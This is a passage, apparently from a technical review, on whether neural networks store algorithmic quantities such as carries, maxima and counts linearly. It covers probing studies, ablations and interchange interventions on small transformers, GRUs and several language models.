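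The figures for the study would differ somewhat, because its sampling method makes some lists mostly positive and others mostly negative. But a probe must have a high R² to show that a network has computed this running maximum. The running maximum became readable only when the loss fell, which does suggest that the network needs it, or something closely related, to solve the task.

### Removing a feature

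To test whether the networks use the features, Naidu and colleagues removed them from the residual stream. They replaced each activation x with the nearest point on the probe's boundary, where w·x + b = 0 and the probe is undecided:

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

The change is along w, so the part of x perpendicular to w stays the same. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), then w·x = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25. Subtracting (10/25)w = 0.4w from x gives x* = (0.8, −0.6), and the probe's sum becomes 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

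For comparison, Naidu and colleagues removed random directions in 32 trials. The table shows the results they report for the carry and the queue.

| Task | Feature | Loss, intact | Loss, feature removed | Loss, random direction removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 100% | 58.8% |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.029 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 100% | 49.6% |
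| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.046 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% | 24.9% |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.011 | 0.056 | 0.011 | 76.8% | 56.4% |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 0.0009 | 0.130 | 0.0049 | 99.7% | 54.6% |

In every row, removing the feature hurts performance far more than removing a random direction does, so the networks clearly depend on the directions that the probes found.

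However, the networks seem to keep most of their information about carries. A network with information about both operands but not the carries would have to guess nearly every answer bit, giving an average loss above 0.6. The actual loss for 16-bit addition is 0.031. Each wrong bit adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so at most 4.5% of the bits can be wrong. Accuracy falls much further because a single wrong bit makes the whole answer wrong. The network may hold a second copy of the carry, or later layers may recompute it.

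The results for the operand bit are harder to explain. Removing it had no effect on 16-bit addition, but reduced accuracy to 7.0% on 32-bit addition and to 93.6% on 64-bit addition. The network must use the bit in 16-bit addition too, because no network can add correctly without it. The chosen probe may come from a layer after the one that uses the bit, which is one of several reasons to interpret ablation results cautiously.

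The intact addition networks get every test problem right, so the researchers must have removed the carry from networks that had already learned the task. The result therefore shows that finished networks use the carry direction, but leaves open whether networks on the plateau used the carry at all.

### Features that become less readable

Surprisingly, at the largest budgets, after networks have mastered a task, linear probes read many of the quiet features less well than before. In the 2025 version of the paper, Naidu and colleagues wrote that these features disappear. In the 2026 version, they state only that the probes' loss increases, though it remains below the loss on random networks. In both versions, they suggest that the networks may be switching to other representations.

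The result has at least three possible explanations. The network may have learned a method that needs less information about the feature, it may have moved the feature to another token, or it may now store the feature nonlinearly. Moving the feature to another layer would not explain the result, because the researchers chose the best layer for each network.

Naidu and colleagues did not train any nonlinear probes, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities. An MLP probe on the same activations would help, especially for the queue. If its accuracy on the queue stayed high while the linear probe's fell, the feature would probably have changed form. For the carry, the MLP probe would also need a raw-input baseline.

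The same comparison is missing for the loud features. The maximum ending here might be absent on the plateau, or present in a nonlinear form that the network only later makes linear. A linear probe could also miss a very small signal. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports that the hidden states of different tokens become nearly parallel during plateaus of this kind. If the differences between problems also shrink, a probe trained with a penalty on large weights could have trouble using them.

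*Refit the Probe* found only small gaps on other algorithmic tasks, which is some reason to expect a small one here. But those tasks did not include a search queue or a running maximum.

### Programs written for transformers

Textbook algorithms may be the wrong source of probe labels. Breadth-first search and Kadane's algorithm process their input one step at a time, while a transformer processes all the tokens it has received in parallel. A network might therefore solve the task with different intermediate values, and a probe for the textbook values would then fail even if the network linearly represents every value it computes.

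RASP is a programming language designed to avoid this mismatch. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes its two main kinds of operation. Select-aggregate operations combine information from several tokens, as attention does, and elementwise operations work on each token separately, as feed-forward layers do. For example, a RASP program can find the most common letter in a text by averaging the one-hot codes of all the letters to get each letter's share, then picking the letter with the largest share. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L, a restricted version for transformers that generate text from left to right.

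*Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* (ICML 2026) studies transformers that can solve algorithmic problems unlike those in their training data. It uses the intermediate values of RASP-L programs as probe targets. For several algorithms, linear probes could decode these values. Interventions also showed that the networks need the subspaces found by the probes to reach high accuracy.

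This is better evidence than a carry that a probe can read in one respect, because the labels come from a procedure that a transformer could run. But several programs can solve the same task and may share some intermediate values, so a successful probe for one value does not show that the network follows the whole program.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the opposite direction. They translated trained transformers into programs in a variant of RASP. They prove that an exact translation exists if each layer's normalisation step can be replaced by a linear one, and that the residual stream is then a weighted sum of the program's variables:

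h = C₁v₁ + C₂v₂ + … + C_k v_k

The theorem does not prove that the features are linear. The program treats the whole output of each feed-forward layer as a variable, so the theorem holds however that output encodes features. The number of variables can also grow exponentially with the number of layers.

The second half of the method is more informative. Huang and colleagues removed every part of the program that had little effect on the answers, then tried to replace each feed-forward output with Cw, a linear function of a simple variable w, such as the one-hot code of the largest entry in a list. They accepted a simplified program only if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. A successful replacement is good evidence that the layer writes the simple variable linearly, at least as far as the network's answers depend on it.

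In transformers that could handle longer inputs than they were trained on, the method often found short programs for tasks such as copying, finding the majority and matching brackets. It failed on transformers that could not handle longer inputs. So when a probe fails to find an algorithmic feature, it is worth first checking whether the network has learned a general algorithm.

### Transformers compiled from programs

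Tracr translates a RASP program directly into the weights of a transformer, without any training. Researchers then know exactly what every variable is and where to find it, but they can't use the compiled model to test whether learned features are linear, because the compiler makes its features linear by design. *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) explains that each dimension of a compiled transformer's residual stream corresponds to a particular value of a variable in the program, so a linear probe for that value only has to find the right coordinate.

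Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones in ways that favour this layout. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that they often have more layers than they need and much larger activations than usual, so several variables don't have to share the same dimensions. They are still useful for checking a probing method, since a linear probe that fails to find a variable in them must be faulty.

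Vergara-Browne and Soto used compiled transformers to give a trained model linear features. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on three tasks and added a training objective that rewarded it for encoding the compiled transformer's variables linearly. Adding noise to these variables harmed the model more than adding it in random directions, so the model used them.

The linear variables improved accuracy on a bracket-matching task but not on integer addition. On bracket sequences three times as long as those in training, accuracy was 98.5% with the linear variables and 88.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. On addition, accuracy on ordinary test problems was 95.0% with the linear variables and 99.7% without them. On problems with cascading carries, it was 47.8% with them and 49.1% without them. A language model can thus represent the right variables as linear features without being able to apply the algorithm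 reliably to harder cases.

### Networks that store tokens by size

The clearest case of a nonlinear intermediate state comes from a simpler task. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read a sequence of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 possible tokens, and then repeat it. A GRU reads one token at a time and stores all its memory in a single state vector, so this vector must contain the whole sequence by the end of the input.

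One would expect each position to have its own directions in the state vector. The smallest networks instead seem to use the same directions for every position and mark the position by size. Suppose that there are only two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and that the network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The state for "bab" is then

(0, 1) + 0.1·(1, 0) + 0.01·(0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01)

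The largest coordinate belongs to b, so the network writes b first. It receives b as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves (0.1, 0.01). Now a has the largest coordinate, and after the network subtracts it, b remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

In this example, a linear probe can read the first token perfectly but not the second. The two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so only the b coordinate matters:

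| Sequence | aaa | aab | aba | abb | baa | bab | bba | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b coordinate | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Second token is b | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Reading the second token is like working out the second digit of a number from its size. The answer changes three times along the line, so the best threshold classifies only six of the eight sequences correctly, and a linear regression has an R² of about 0.01.

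### How the interventions revealed it

Csordás and colleagues first tested the linear hypothesis. They searched for a rotation of the state vector that would give each position its own set of coordinates, then swapped coordinates between two sequences. For example, they could take the state for "xdyc" and replace the coordinates for positions 1 and 3 with those from the state for "bqar". If each position has its own coordinates, the network should then output "bdac".

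This worked in large networks but never in the smallest. A later attempt gave separate coordinates to each pair of neighbouring tokens, which helped only in medium-sized and large networks.

They found the clue to the small networks in the update gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state:

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × new input

In a network with 64 state dimensions, z decreased gradually and at about the same rate in all dimensions, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. To test this idea, the researchers learned a vector E for each token and a scale s for each position, which consists mainly of an exponential term. To replace one token with another at position j, they added

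sⱼ × (E(new token) − E(old token))

The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence.

| State dimensions | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coordinates for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate coordinates for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

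The onion edit also works in large networks, which have separate coordinates for each position, so its success alone cannot show that a network stores position by size. The edit adds a vector that depends on the token and the position, which should work in any network whose state is a sum of such vectors. It also gives each dimension its own scale, making it more flexible than the simple picture of an onion. The evidence for onions in small networks comes from this result together with the failed linear edits and the gradually closing gates. Replacing the exponential scale with one that changed steadily from position to position reduced accuracy at 64 dimensions from 87% to 21%.

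Neither a linear probe nor an MLP could decode the whole sequence at once from the 64-dimensional state, and their scores were similarly low. The state must still contain the sequence, because the network repeats 97% of sequences without error. A probe built to decode and remove one token at a time reached 98% accuracy. The MLP's failure therefore shows only that it did not learn this procedure, not that the sequence is absent from the state. A nonlinear probe can miss information that the network uses.

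### Why larger networks differ

A network that gives each combination of 30 tokens and nine positions its own direction has to distinguish 270 directions, while an onion needs only 30. Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use onions to save space. A network with 1,024 dimensions has more room, and unlike a small network's gates, its gates close sharply, at different positions for different dimensions. Once a dimension's gate z is zero, that dimension keeps its value while later tokens are stored in other dimensions.

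Lack of space does not fully explain the onions, because small GRUs that did not receive their own output as input while repeating the sequence stored the positions linearly, even with 64 dimensions or fewer. An onion depends on this feedback because the network uses its output to determine which token to subtract. The small networks therefore seem to learn onions when space is limited and the task lets them peel the layers in order.

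The network builds an onion representation by adding one vector per token, but a linear probe still cannot decode most of it because the vectors for the same token at different positions point in nearly the same direction. Doubling a token's vector would move the token towards an earlier position, whereas Olah's definition requires doubling to make the token more intense.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) also finds a sum of this kind in a GRU trained to reverse lists. The GRU's state has a tensor product structure, which combines a vector for each letter with a vector for its position. The onion is the special case where the position vector has shrunk to a single number. A linear probe can separate the positions if their vectors are linearly independent, but not if they are single numbers.

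Network size therefore matters when comparing such studies. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trains recurrent networks with 256 dimensions to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. There are only 120 combinations of token and position, so these networks have enough dimensions to give each combination its own direction.

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect that similar representations could arise in them, since language models have to fit a huge number of features into a relatively small residual stream. However, an onion representation suits only tasks that read a memory in order or in reverse, and a transformer that repeats a sequence can use attention to look up each earlier token directly.

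## Are maxima and counts stored linearly?

Attention can also find the largest number in a list. At each token, an attention head scores every token it can attend to, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the tokens' vectors with these weights. If the score rises steeply with the size of a number, nearly all the weight goes to the largest number, and the head copies it. One exercise in *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) is to construct a head that returns the exact maximum under "hard" attention, where the highest score takes all the weight. One solution uses each number both as its own score and as the value to copy.

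### Transformers that find the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible lists.

The learned weights work the same way. Increasing a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. In the list 12, 47, 30, 46, the head therefore gives 47 a weight of about 0.77, 46 about 0.23, and the others almost nothing. The head copies the tokens in these proportions, so 47 gets the highest output score. The order of the list hardly matters, since accuracy stayed the same when Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position.

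The hardest lists contain one maximum and three copies of the number just below it. With 47 and three 46s, the maximum gets 53% of the weight. With four 46s it would get 46%, so the same head could fail on a list of five. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that ordinary attention always has this problem once lists are long enough. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no item in a list of n can have a weight above e^δ/n. They trained a model on lists of up to 16 items, and its attention picked out the maximum at those lengths but spread across more items on longer lists. A probe that reads the maximum from short lists may therefore fail on long ones because the head's output has drifted towards an average.

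### Position, identity and value

A researcher can label the maximum of the list 12, 47, 30, 46 by its position (second), its identity (the token "47") or its value (the number 47, as a regression target). A probe can succeed on one of these labels and fail on another.

In the models that Gross and colleagues trained, the identity of the maximum is linearly readable because the output step is a linear classifier, which picks the right one of 64 classes 99.92% of the time. Reading the maximum's value by regression is harder, because the copied vectors would have to lie along some direction in order of the numbers they represent. The embeddings must contain such a direction, since the attention scores depend on it, but the head does not have to copy it. If the 64 copied vectors pointed in random directions in the models' 32-dimensional space and all maxima were equally common, a regression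 on the value would explain only about half the variance. The maximum's position should be hard to read at the last token, because the head's output hardly depends on the order of the list.

The raw-input baselines differ just as much. A linear classifier can find the position of the maximum from the plain values by using each number as the score for its position. It can also find the identity of the maximum from one-hot inputs. For a list of n numbers, it gives each candidate one point for every time it appears and subtracts n points for every larger number in the list. The maximum has a positive score, larger candidates have a score of zero, and smaller ones have negative scores.

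| Label for the maximum of ten numbers | Linear probe | Score from the inputs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Classifier | 100% accuracy from plain values |
| Identity | Classifier | 100% accuracy from one-hot inputs |
| Value | Regression | R² of 0.25 from plain values, 0.57 from one-hot inputs |

A probe can therefore predict position or identity with high accuracy from a layer that has only gathered the numbers. Of the three labels, a linear probe can beat the raw-input baseline only on the value.

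### The position of the maximum in Llama

In *大規模言語モデルの数値系列解釈メカニズムの解明に向けて* (roughly, "Towards explaining how large language models interpret number sequences"), 新井, 石垣 and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 999. At each number, a linear probe predicted the position of the largest number so far. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, the correct positions, counting from zero, are 0, 0, 2 and 2.

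Accuracy rose from 35% in the first layer to 79% in the layers just before the middle, then fell to 73% in the last. Guessing from a token's place in the list alone would give 29% accuracy, and guessing from both its place and the current number would give 41%. The middle layers must therefore hold information about earlier numbers. But a linear classifier given all the numbers could reach 100%, so Llama could have produced this result without comparing them.

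The probes were much worse at finding the second-largest number (53% at best) and the third-largest (40%), and prompting the model for these numbers did not help. The researchers conclude that this information is hard to extract from the model. This may be partly because the probes are linear. If a linear classifier gives the same answer for two inputs, it must also give that answer for their average. The middle number is the second largest in both 9, 6, 1 and 1, 6, 9, but it is the largest in their average, 5, 6, 5. So no linear classifier on the plain values can always find the second-largest number. Even if Llama stored the whole list perfectly, the linear probe would do worse on this label than on the maximum.

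An MLP probe on the same activations would help test this explanation, as would a linear probe for the position of the smallest number. The plain values reveal the smallest number as easily as the largest, so similar accuracy on both would suggest that Llama has gathered the numbers without identifying the maximum.

The researchers first tried to predict the maximum's value by regression, but the probe did not train well enough to give stable results. They take this as a sign that Llama mainly stores the maximum's position rather than its size. This is weak evidence, because ridge regression has an exact solution, so the failure may come from the training method. At the second number in a list, the current number alone explains 37.5% of the variance in the maximum so far. Since linear probes can usually read a number's size at its own token, a properly fitted regression should not fail completely.

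### A maximum and a count in the same model

In 2026, researchers probed Qwen3-8B for both a maximum and a count. In the maximum task, the model read passages such as "A red box shows 7. A red box shows 3." and had to give the largest number, which was between 1 and 9. Each passage had two, four or six relevant numbers, sometimes with three distractors. The count was the number of things of a given kind in a passage, also from 1 to 9. The best linear probe had an R² of 0.757 for the maximum and above 0.99 for the count.

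The formula 3/(n + 2) gives raw-input baselines of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.38 for lists of two, four and six independent, evenly distributed numbers. The numbers in the test passages cannot have been independent, so the score of 0.757 may not be as good as it looks next to these baselines. Qwen3-8B answered "1" every time and was right in 11.1% of the passages, so all the relevant numbers were 1 in a ninth of them. With two independent numbers from 1 to 9, this would happen in one passage out of 81, and with more numbers even less often.

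The researchers probably chose the maximum first, with each value from 1 to 9 equally likely. If they then drew the other numbers uniformly from 1 to that maximum, the sum of the list would predict the maximum much better. A linear regression on the raw values would have an R² of about 0.85 for all three list lengths, higher than the probe's score. The probe therefore gives no clear evidence that Qwen3-8B computes the maximum. It is also weak evidence that the maximum is missing, because the probe was trained on only 207 passages and the activations have 4,096 dimensions.

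Counts are easier than maxima for a linear probe to recover, even before the network has computed anything. A count is a sum with one term per word, so a linear probe on one-hot inputs can recover it with an R² of 1. A large difference between the two scores could therefore appear in a layer that only gathers its inputs.

The count was already readable at layer 0, with an R² of 0.960. If the last token is the same in every prompt, its embedding contains no information about the count, so layer 0 presumably includes the first round of attention. One round of attention can encode the length of a prompt, which often rises with the count. Suppose a prompt has 20 fixed tokens plus two for each item, and a head spreads its attention evenly. With n items, the first token gets a weight of 1/(20 + 2n). For counts from 1 to 9, a linear regression on this weight predicts n with an R² of 0.98, although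 the head treats items like any other tokens.

The Qwen3-8B passages contained distractor words, which weaken the link between length and count but may not remove it, so the probe could still be using length to predict the count. To rule this out, researchers can vary the amount of filler independently of the count and compare the probe with one given only the prompt's length.

### Counts that the model gets wrong

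Linear probes can often recover a count even when the model answers incorrectly. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. Accuracy on lists of common words ranged from about 30% to 89%. When a model was wrong, a linear regression on its last layer, rounded to the nearest whole number, gave the true count in 85% to 96% of cases. With shuffled labels, it was right about 7% of the time. A probe for the model's wrong answer was right only 40% to 76% of the time.

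The Qwen3-8B researchers propose that the output step cannot use the direction that encodes the count. The output matrix has one row for each possible next token. If the row for "5" is at right angles to the count direction, moving along that direction does not change the score for "5". Across the four models they studied, the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the digit rows averaged at most 0.032. It was 0.013 for a random direction in Qwen3-8B and 0.115 for a probe that predicts the model's actual next token. *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, also places the failure of single-digit counting at the output step.

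A probe's weights can differ from the direction in which a network writes a feature, so the probe's cosine is an imperfect measure of what the output step can read. Directions computed from average activations and from principal components may be closer to the written direction. Their cosines were 0.038 and 0.040, which are small but about three times the random value.

To test their explanation, the researchers retrained the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9 and left the rest of Qwen3-8B unchanged. The table gives the accuracy when the model could choose only among these nine digits. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe's rounded predictions.

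| Task | Original model | Retrained digit rows | Rounded linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting things in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Counting characters | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Length of a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100% |

The retrained rows are in effect a nine-way linear probe inside the model. Their success confirms that the count is linearly readable from the last layer, but the original model may never have used it.

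The low score on passages may partly come from how the researchers fitted the rows, which seems to have been by ridge regression. Suppose that an activation holds only the count n, along one direction. Regressing "is the count k?" on n then gives the score

1/9 + (k − 5)(n − 5)/60

The digit 9 has the highest score for every count above 5, and the digit 1 has the highest score for every count below 5. No digit in between ever has the highest score alone, although rounding the output of a single regression would give every count correctly. Qwen3-8B showed a milder version of this pattern. The retrained rows were right for at least 92% of passages with a count of 1 or 2, 31% with a count of 7 and 72% with a count of 9. Training the rows by gradient descent raised overall accuracy only to 67.5%, so the fitting method cannot be the whole explanation.

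The repair fails when the model can write freely, choosing among about 152,000 tokens. It then usually writes other words before a number. In one test, which scored the first number written within eight tokens, the original model was correct in 25.5% of cases. With the retrained rows, the model never wrote a digit in those eight tokens, so its accuracy was 0%.

A second repair added small trainable matrices, with 7.67 million weights in total, to the attention layers' query and value steps. The model then answered 83.1% of a mix of counting and addition problems correctly when writing freely. The researchers argue that the change in attention strengthens the count signal before it reaches the output. After this training, the correct digit's median rank among all tokens at the last layer improved from 55,980 to 1.

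However, one of their comparisons does not fit this explanation well. With a single random seed on the passage task, training similar matrices in the feed-forward layers gave 96.0% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for the query and value steps. Yet the correct digit's rank in the feed-forward version, by the same measure, was still only 3,384. Successful retraining can therefore show that a model is able to learn the task without showing why it failed before.

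### A count on a curve

A count can have a high linear score and still lie on a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can continue text with a fixed line width and start new lines in the right places. To do this, it has to track the number of characters in the current line, although its input is tokens of varying length, with no visual layout. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, so the probe gap, the improvement from using a nonlinear probe, can be at most 0.015.

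They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to explain 95% of the variation between them. If the model stored the count along a line, one dimension would explain nearly all of it. A linear probe still works because the curve rises fairly steadily along some direction, as a spiral staircase rises while it turns.

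Precision is limited either way. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters. A classifier with a separate class for each count also had a typical error of five characters.

The extra dimensions help the model compare the current count i with the line width k. Attention compares two vectors by taking their dot product. If both numbers lay along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i·k, which keeps growing with i and has no peak near i = k. On a circle, the dot product can be cos(w(i − k)), which is highest when the two numbers are equal. Rotating one vector moves the peak to just before the line of text is full. Gurnee and colleagues found several attention heads that do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of how many characters remain.

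A curve also keeps neighbouring counts apart without very long vectors. Along a single direction, 150 counts would have to either sit very close together or span a very wide range of activations.

For the last step, the model places the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A word fits if its length is no more than the number of characters remaining, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91.

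Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace mainly harmed line-break prediction. In one passage, replacing only the activation's component in this subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line. Gurnee and colleagues report that their first attempts at probing made little progress because they chose the wrong labels, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

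*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) found a similar split among attention heads when a model writes a sentence of a requested length. Three heads each respond most strongly at a different stage of the sentence, and their combined output peaks just before the target length.

The evidence for similar curves elsewhere is mixed. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied four kinds of ordered quantity in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. For the column number in a table, one dimension explained over 90% of the variation between averages, and linear probes were at least 98% accurate. One dimension was also enough for bracket nesting depth, but in the smaller Gemma model the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and the main direction mostly separated depth 0 from the rest. The sizes of numbers in ordinary text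 needed four or five dimensions and showed no clear order.

Linear probes also stop working outside the range of their training data, which is a further sign of a curve. The probes that Ait Hou and colleagues trained do not extrapolate to longer lists. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how many identical items 205 models could count exactly. The median limit was 50 and the highest was 627. They fitted linear probes to counts below the limit in six open models and applied them to larger counts. In an early layer of five models, the prediction kept rising, but at only 30% to 50% of its earlier rate. In the last layer of all six, it fell as the true count rose.

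In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that neighbouring high counts lie three to six times closer together than neighbouring low counts in two models with about 30 billion parameters. A curve could explain all these results, but so could a straight scale with shrinking steps or a model's partial failure to keep count.

### Has anyone found a maximum that is stored nonlinearly?

None of these studies shows a maximum stored nonlinearly. The studies of Llama and Qwen3-8B used only linear probes, as did the earlier work on the running maximum in Kadane's algorithm. The low probe scores have simpler explanations than nonlinear storage, such as a failed regression, too little training data, or a layer that holds the numbers but not their maximum. In the small transformers trained by Gross and colleagues, the maximum's identity is linearly readable at the output.

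A maximum could still lie on a curve, as the line-length count does, but a linear probe might read it well anyway. A large probe gap would not be enough to show that the maximum is stored nonlinearly, because an MLP can compute it from the stored numbers. The researcher would also have to show that the smaller numbers are gone from the layer, or that changing the proposed nonlinear feature changes the model's answer as predicted.

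## Does the network use what the probe can read?

Linear probes can recover counts that a model gets wrong, so a readable quantity need not affect the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied the same problem in a task where a formula supplies the intermediate steps. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D (0 for the units digit), and must output

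⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, let N = 500, B = 8 and D = 1. Then B^D is 8, and 500/8 is 62.5, which rounds down to 62. The remainder of 62 after division by 8 is 6. This is correct, because 500 is 764 in base 8 and the second digit from the right is 6.

The numbers N ran from 0 to 999 and the bases B from 2 to 30. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B not in their training data. Darade and Thorat then trained linear probes for each quantity in the formula, at every token and layer.

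| Quantity | Value in the example | Where it was most readable | R² | R² from raw N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 8 | Token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D | 62.5 | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N/B^D⌋ | 62 | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 6 | Output token, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities appear in roughly the order of the formula, and the probes score far above the raw-input baselines. This suggests, but does not establish, that the network computes the power, then the quotient, then the remainder.

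Probes could read the intermediate quantities even from untrained copies of the networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training, which is a first reason to doubt that the trained networks use what the probes read. Training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for the quotients at D's token, compared with up to 89% for the answer at the output token.

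Memorisation may explain part of the perfect score for B^D. The probes used data from at most ten bases, and so at most 58 combinations of B and D. Each activation has 384 numbers, enough for a linear probe to learn a separate value for every combination. Darade and Thorat split the examples at random, so the same combinations appeared in the probe's training and test data.

### What the output receives

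In a transformer, information can move from D's token to the output tokens only through attention, so Darade and Thorat first blocked that attention. Accuracy fell to 32%. A network that always answered "00" would score about the same, because the dataset includes a query beyond the highest digit of almost every number. Blocking the attention only from layer 2 onwards left accuracy at 91%, but blocking it from layer 1 onwards reduced accuracy to 35%. The output therefore depends mostly on what D's token holds very early, before the quotient is most readable there.

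This does not show what information the route carries, because probes can already read the quotient fairly well in the early layers. In a more informative experiment, the researchers replaced that information. They ran the network on an original problem and on a "donor" problem that differed in only one of the three inputs. They then reran the original problem, but at every layer the output tokens received the donor run's information from D's token.

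Suppose the original problem is again N = 500, B = 8 and D = 1. With N = 300 in the donor, the quotient at D's token would be 37 instead of 62. If the network used this quotient to produce its answer, the answer would change from 6 to 5, the remainder when 37 is divided by 8. With D = 2 in the donor, the answer should change to 7, the first digit of 764.

| Donor differs in | Network keeps the original answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
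|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The results show that the output does not get the quotient from D's token. A probe at that token can read quantities that also depend on N and B, but only information about D affects the answer along the route from that token to the output.

The network may still compute the quotient at the output tokens, where it could combine N, B and D. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the network would do this, but they searched for a small set of attention connections that could do most of the task. The circuits they found kept about 20% of the connections and reached 93.4% accuracy. In these circuits, information about N, B and D travelled mostly separately until it reached the output.

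The training data may explain this late combination. The researchers trained the networks on prompts with N, B and D in all six orders, but ran the experiments with D last. A token in this kind of transformer can only use earlier tokens, so D's token cannot hold the quotient in the four orders where D comes before N or B. Only the output tokens always come after all three inputs. A network trained only with D last might learn to use the quotient at D's token.

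Weight sharing may explain why the quotient is readable there even if the output does not use it. Darade and Thorat point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every token. Weights that help to combine N, B and D at the output may produce similar combinations elsewhere as a by-product.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces part of one run of the network with the corresponding part of another. It tests a proposed algorithm by comparing the network's new answer with the answer the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

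For example, 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry from the units column, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If an algorithm adds the tens digits and then the carry, replacing the first problem's carry with the second's changes the answer to 81. Researchers look for a part of the network's activation that has the same effect when they swap it. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

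The difficulty is to find the right part. Features rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers first transform the activation with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap some of the transformed coordinates and then undo the transformation:

h_new = φ⁻¹( swap( φ(h_base), φ(h_source) ) )

In the example, h_base is the activation for 27 + 64 and h_source is the one for 18 + 11. A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains φ so that the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

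The map is usually a rotation, so swapping coordinates replaces the base activation's component in some subspace with the source's component. Restricting the map to rotations follows from the linear representation hypothesis, and a search with this restriction would miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of such a variable in a pretrained large language model. If most searches can only find linearly stored variables, however, that is weak evidence that no nonlinear ones exist.

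### Why unrestricted maps prove too much

Allowing any invertible map seems the obvious way to include nonlinear features. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues, mentioned earlier in connection with Othello-GPT, shows why this fails. It has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that produces it.
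- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, there is always a map that makes the network match any algorithm for the task perfectly. The proof constructs one:

1. Every input has its own activation, so a map can recode the activations in such a way that each single coordinate identifies the input.
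2. Assign a coordinate to each of the algorithm's variables. Since the coordinate identifies the input, it also determines the variable's value.
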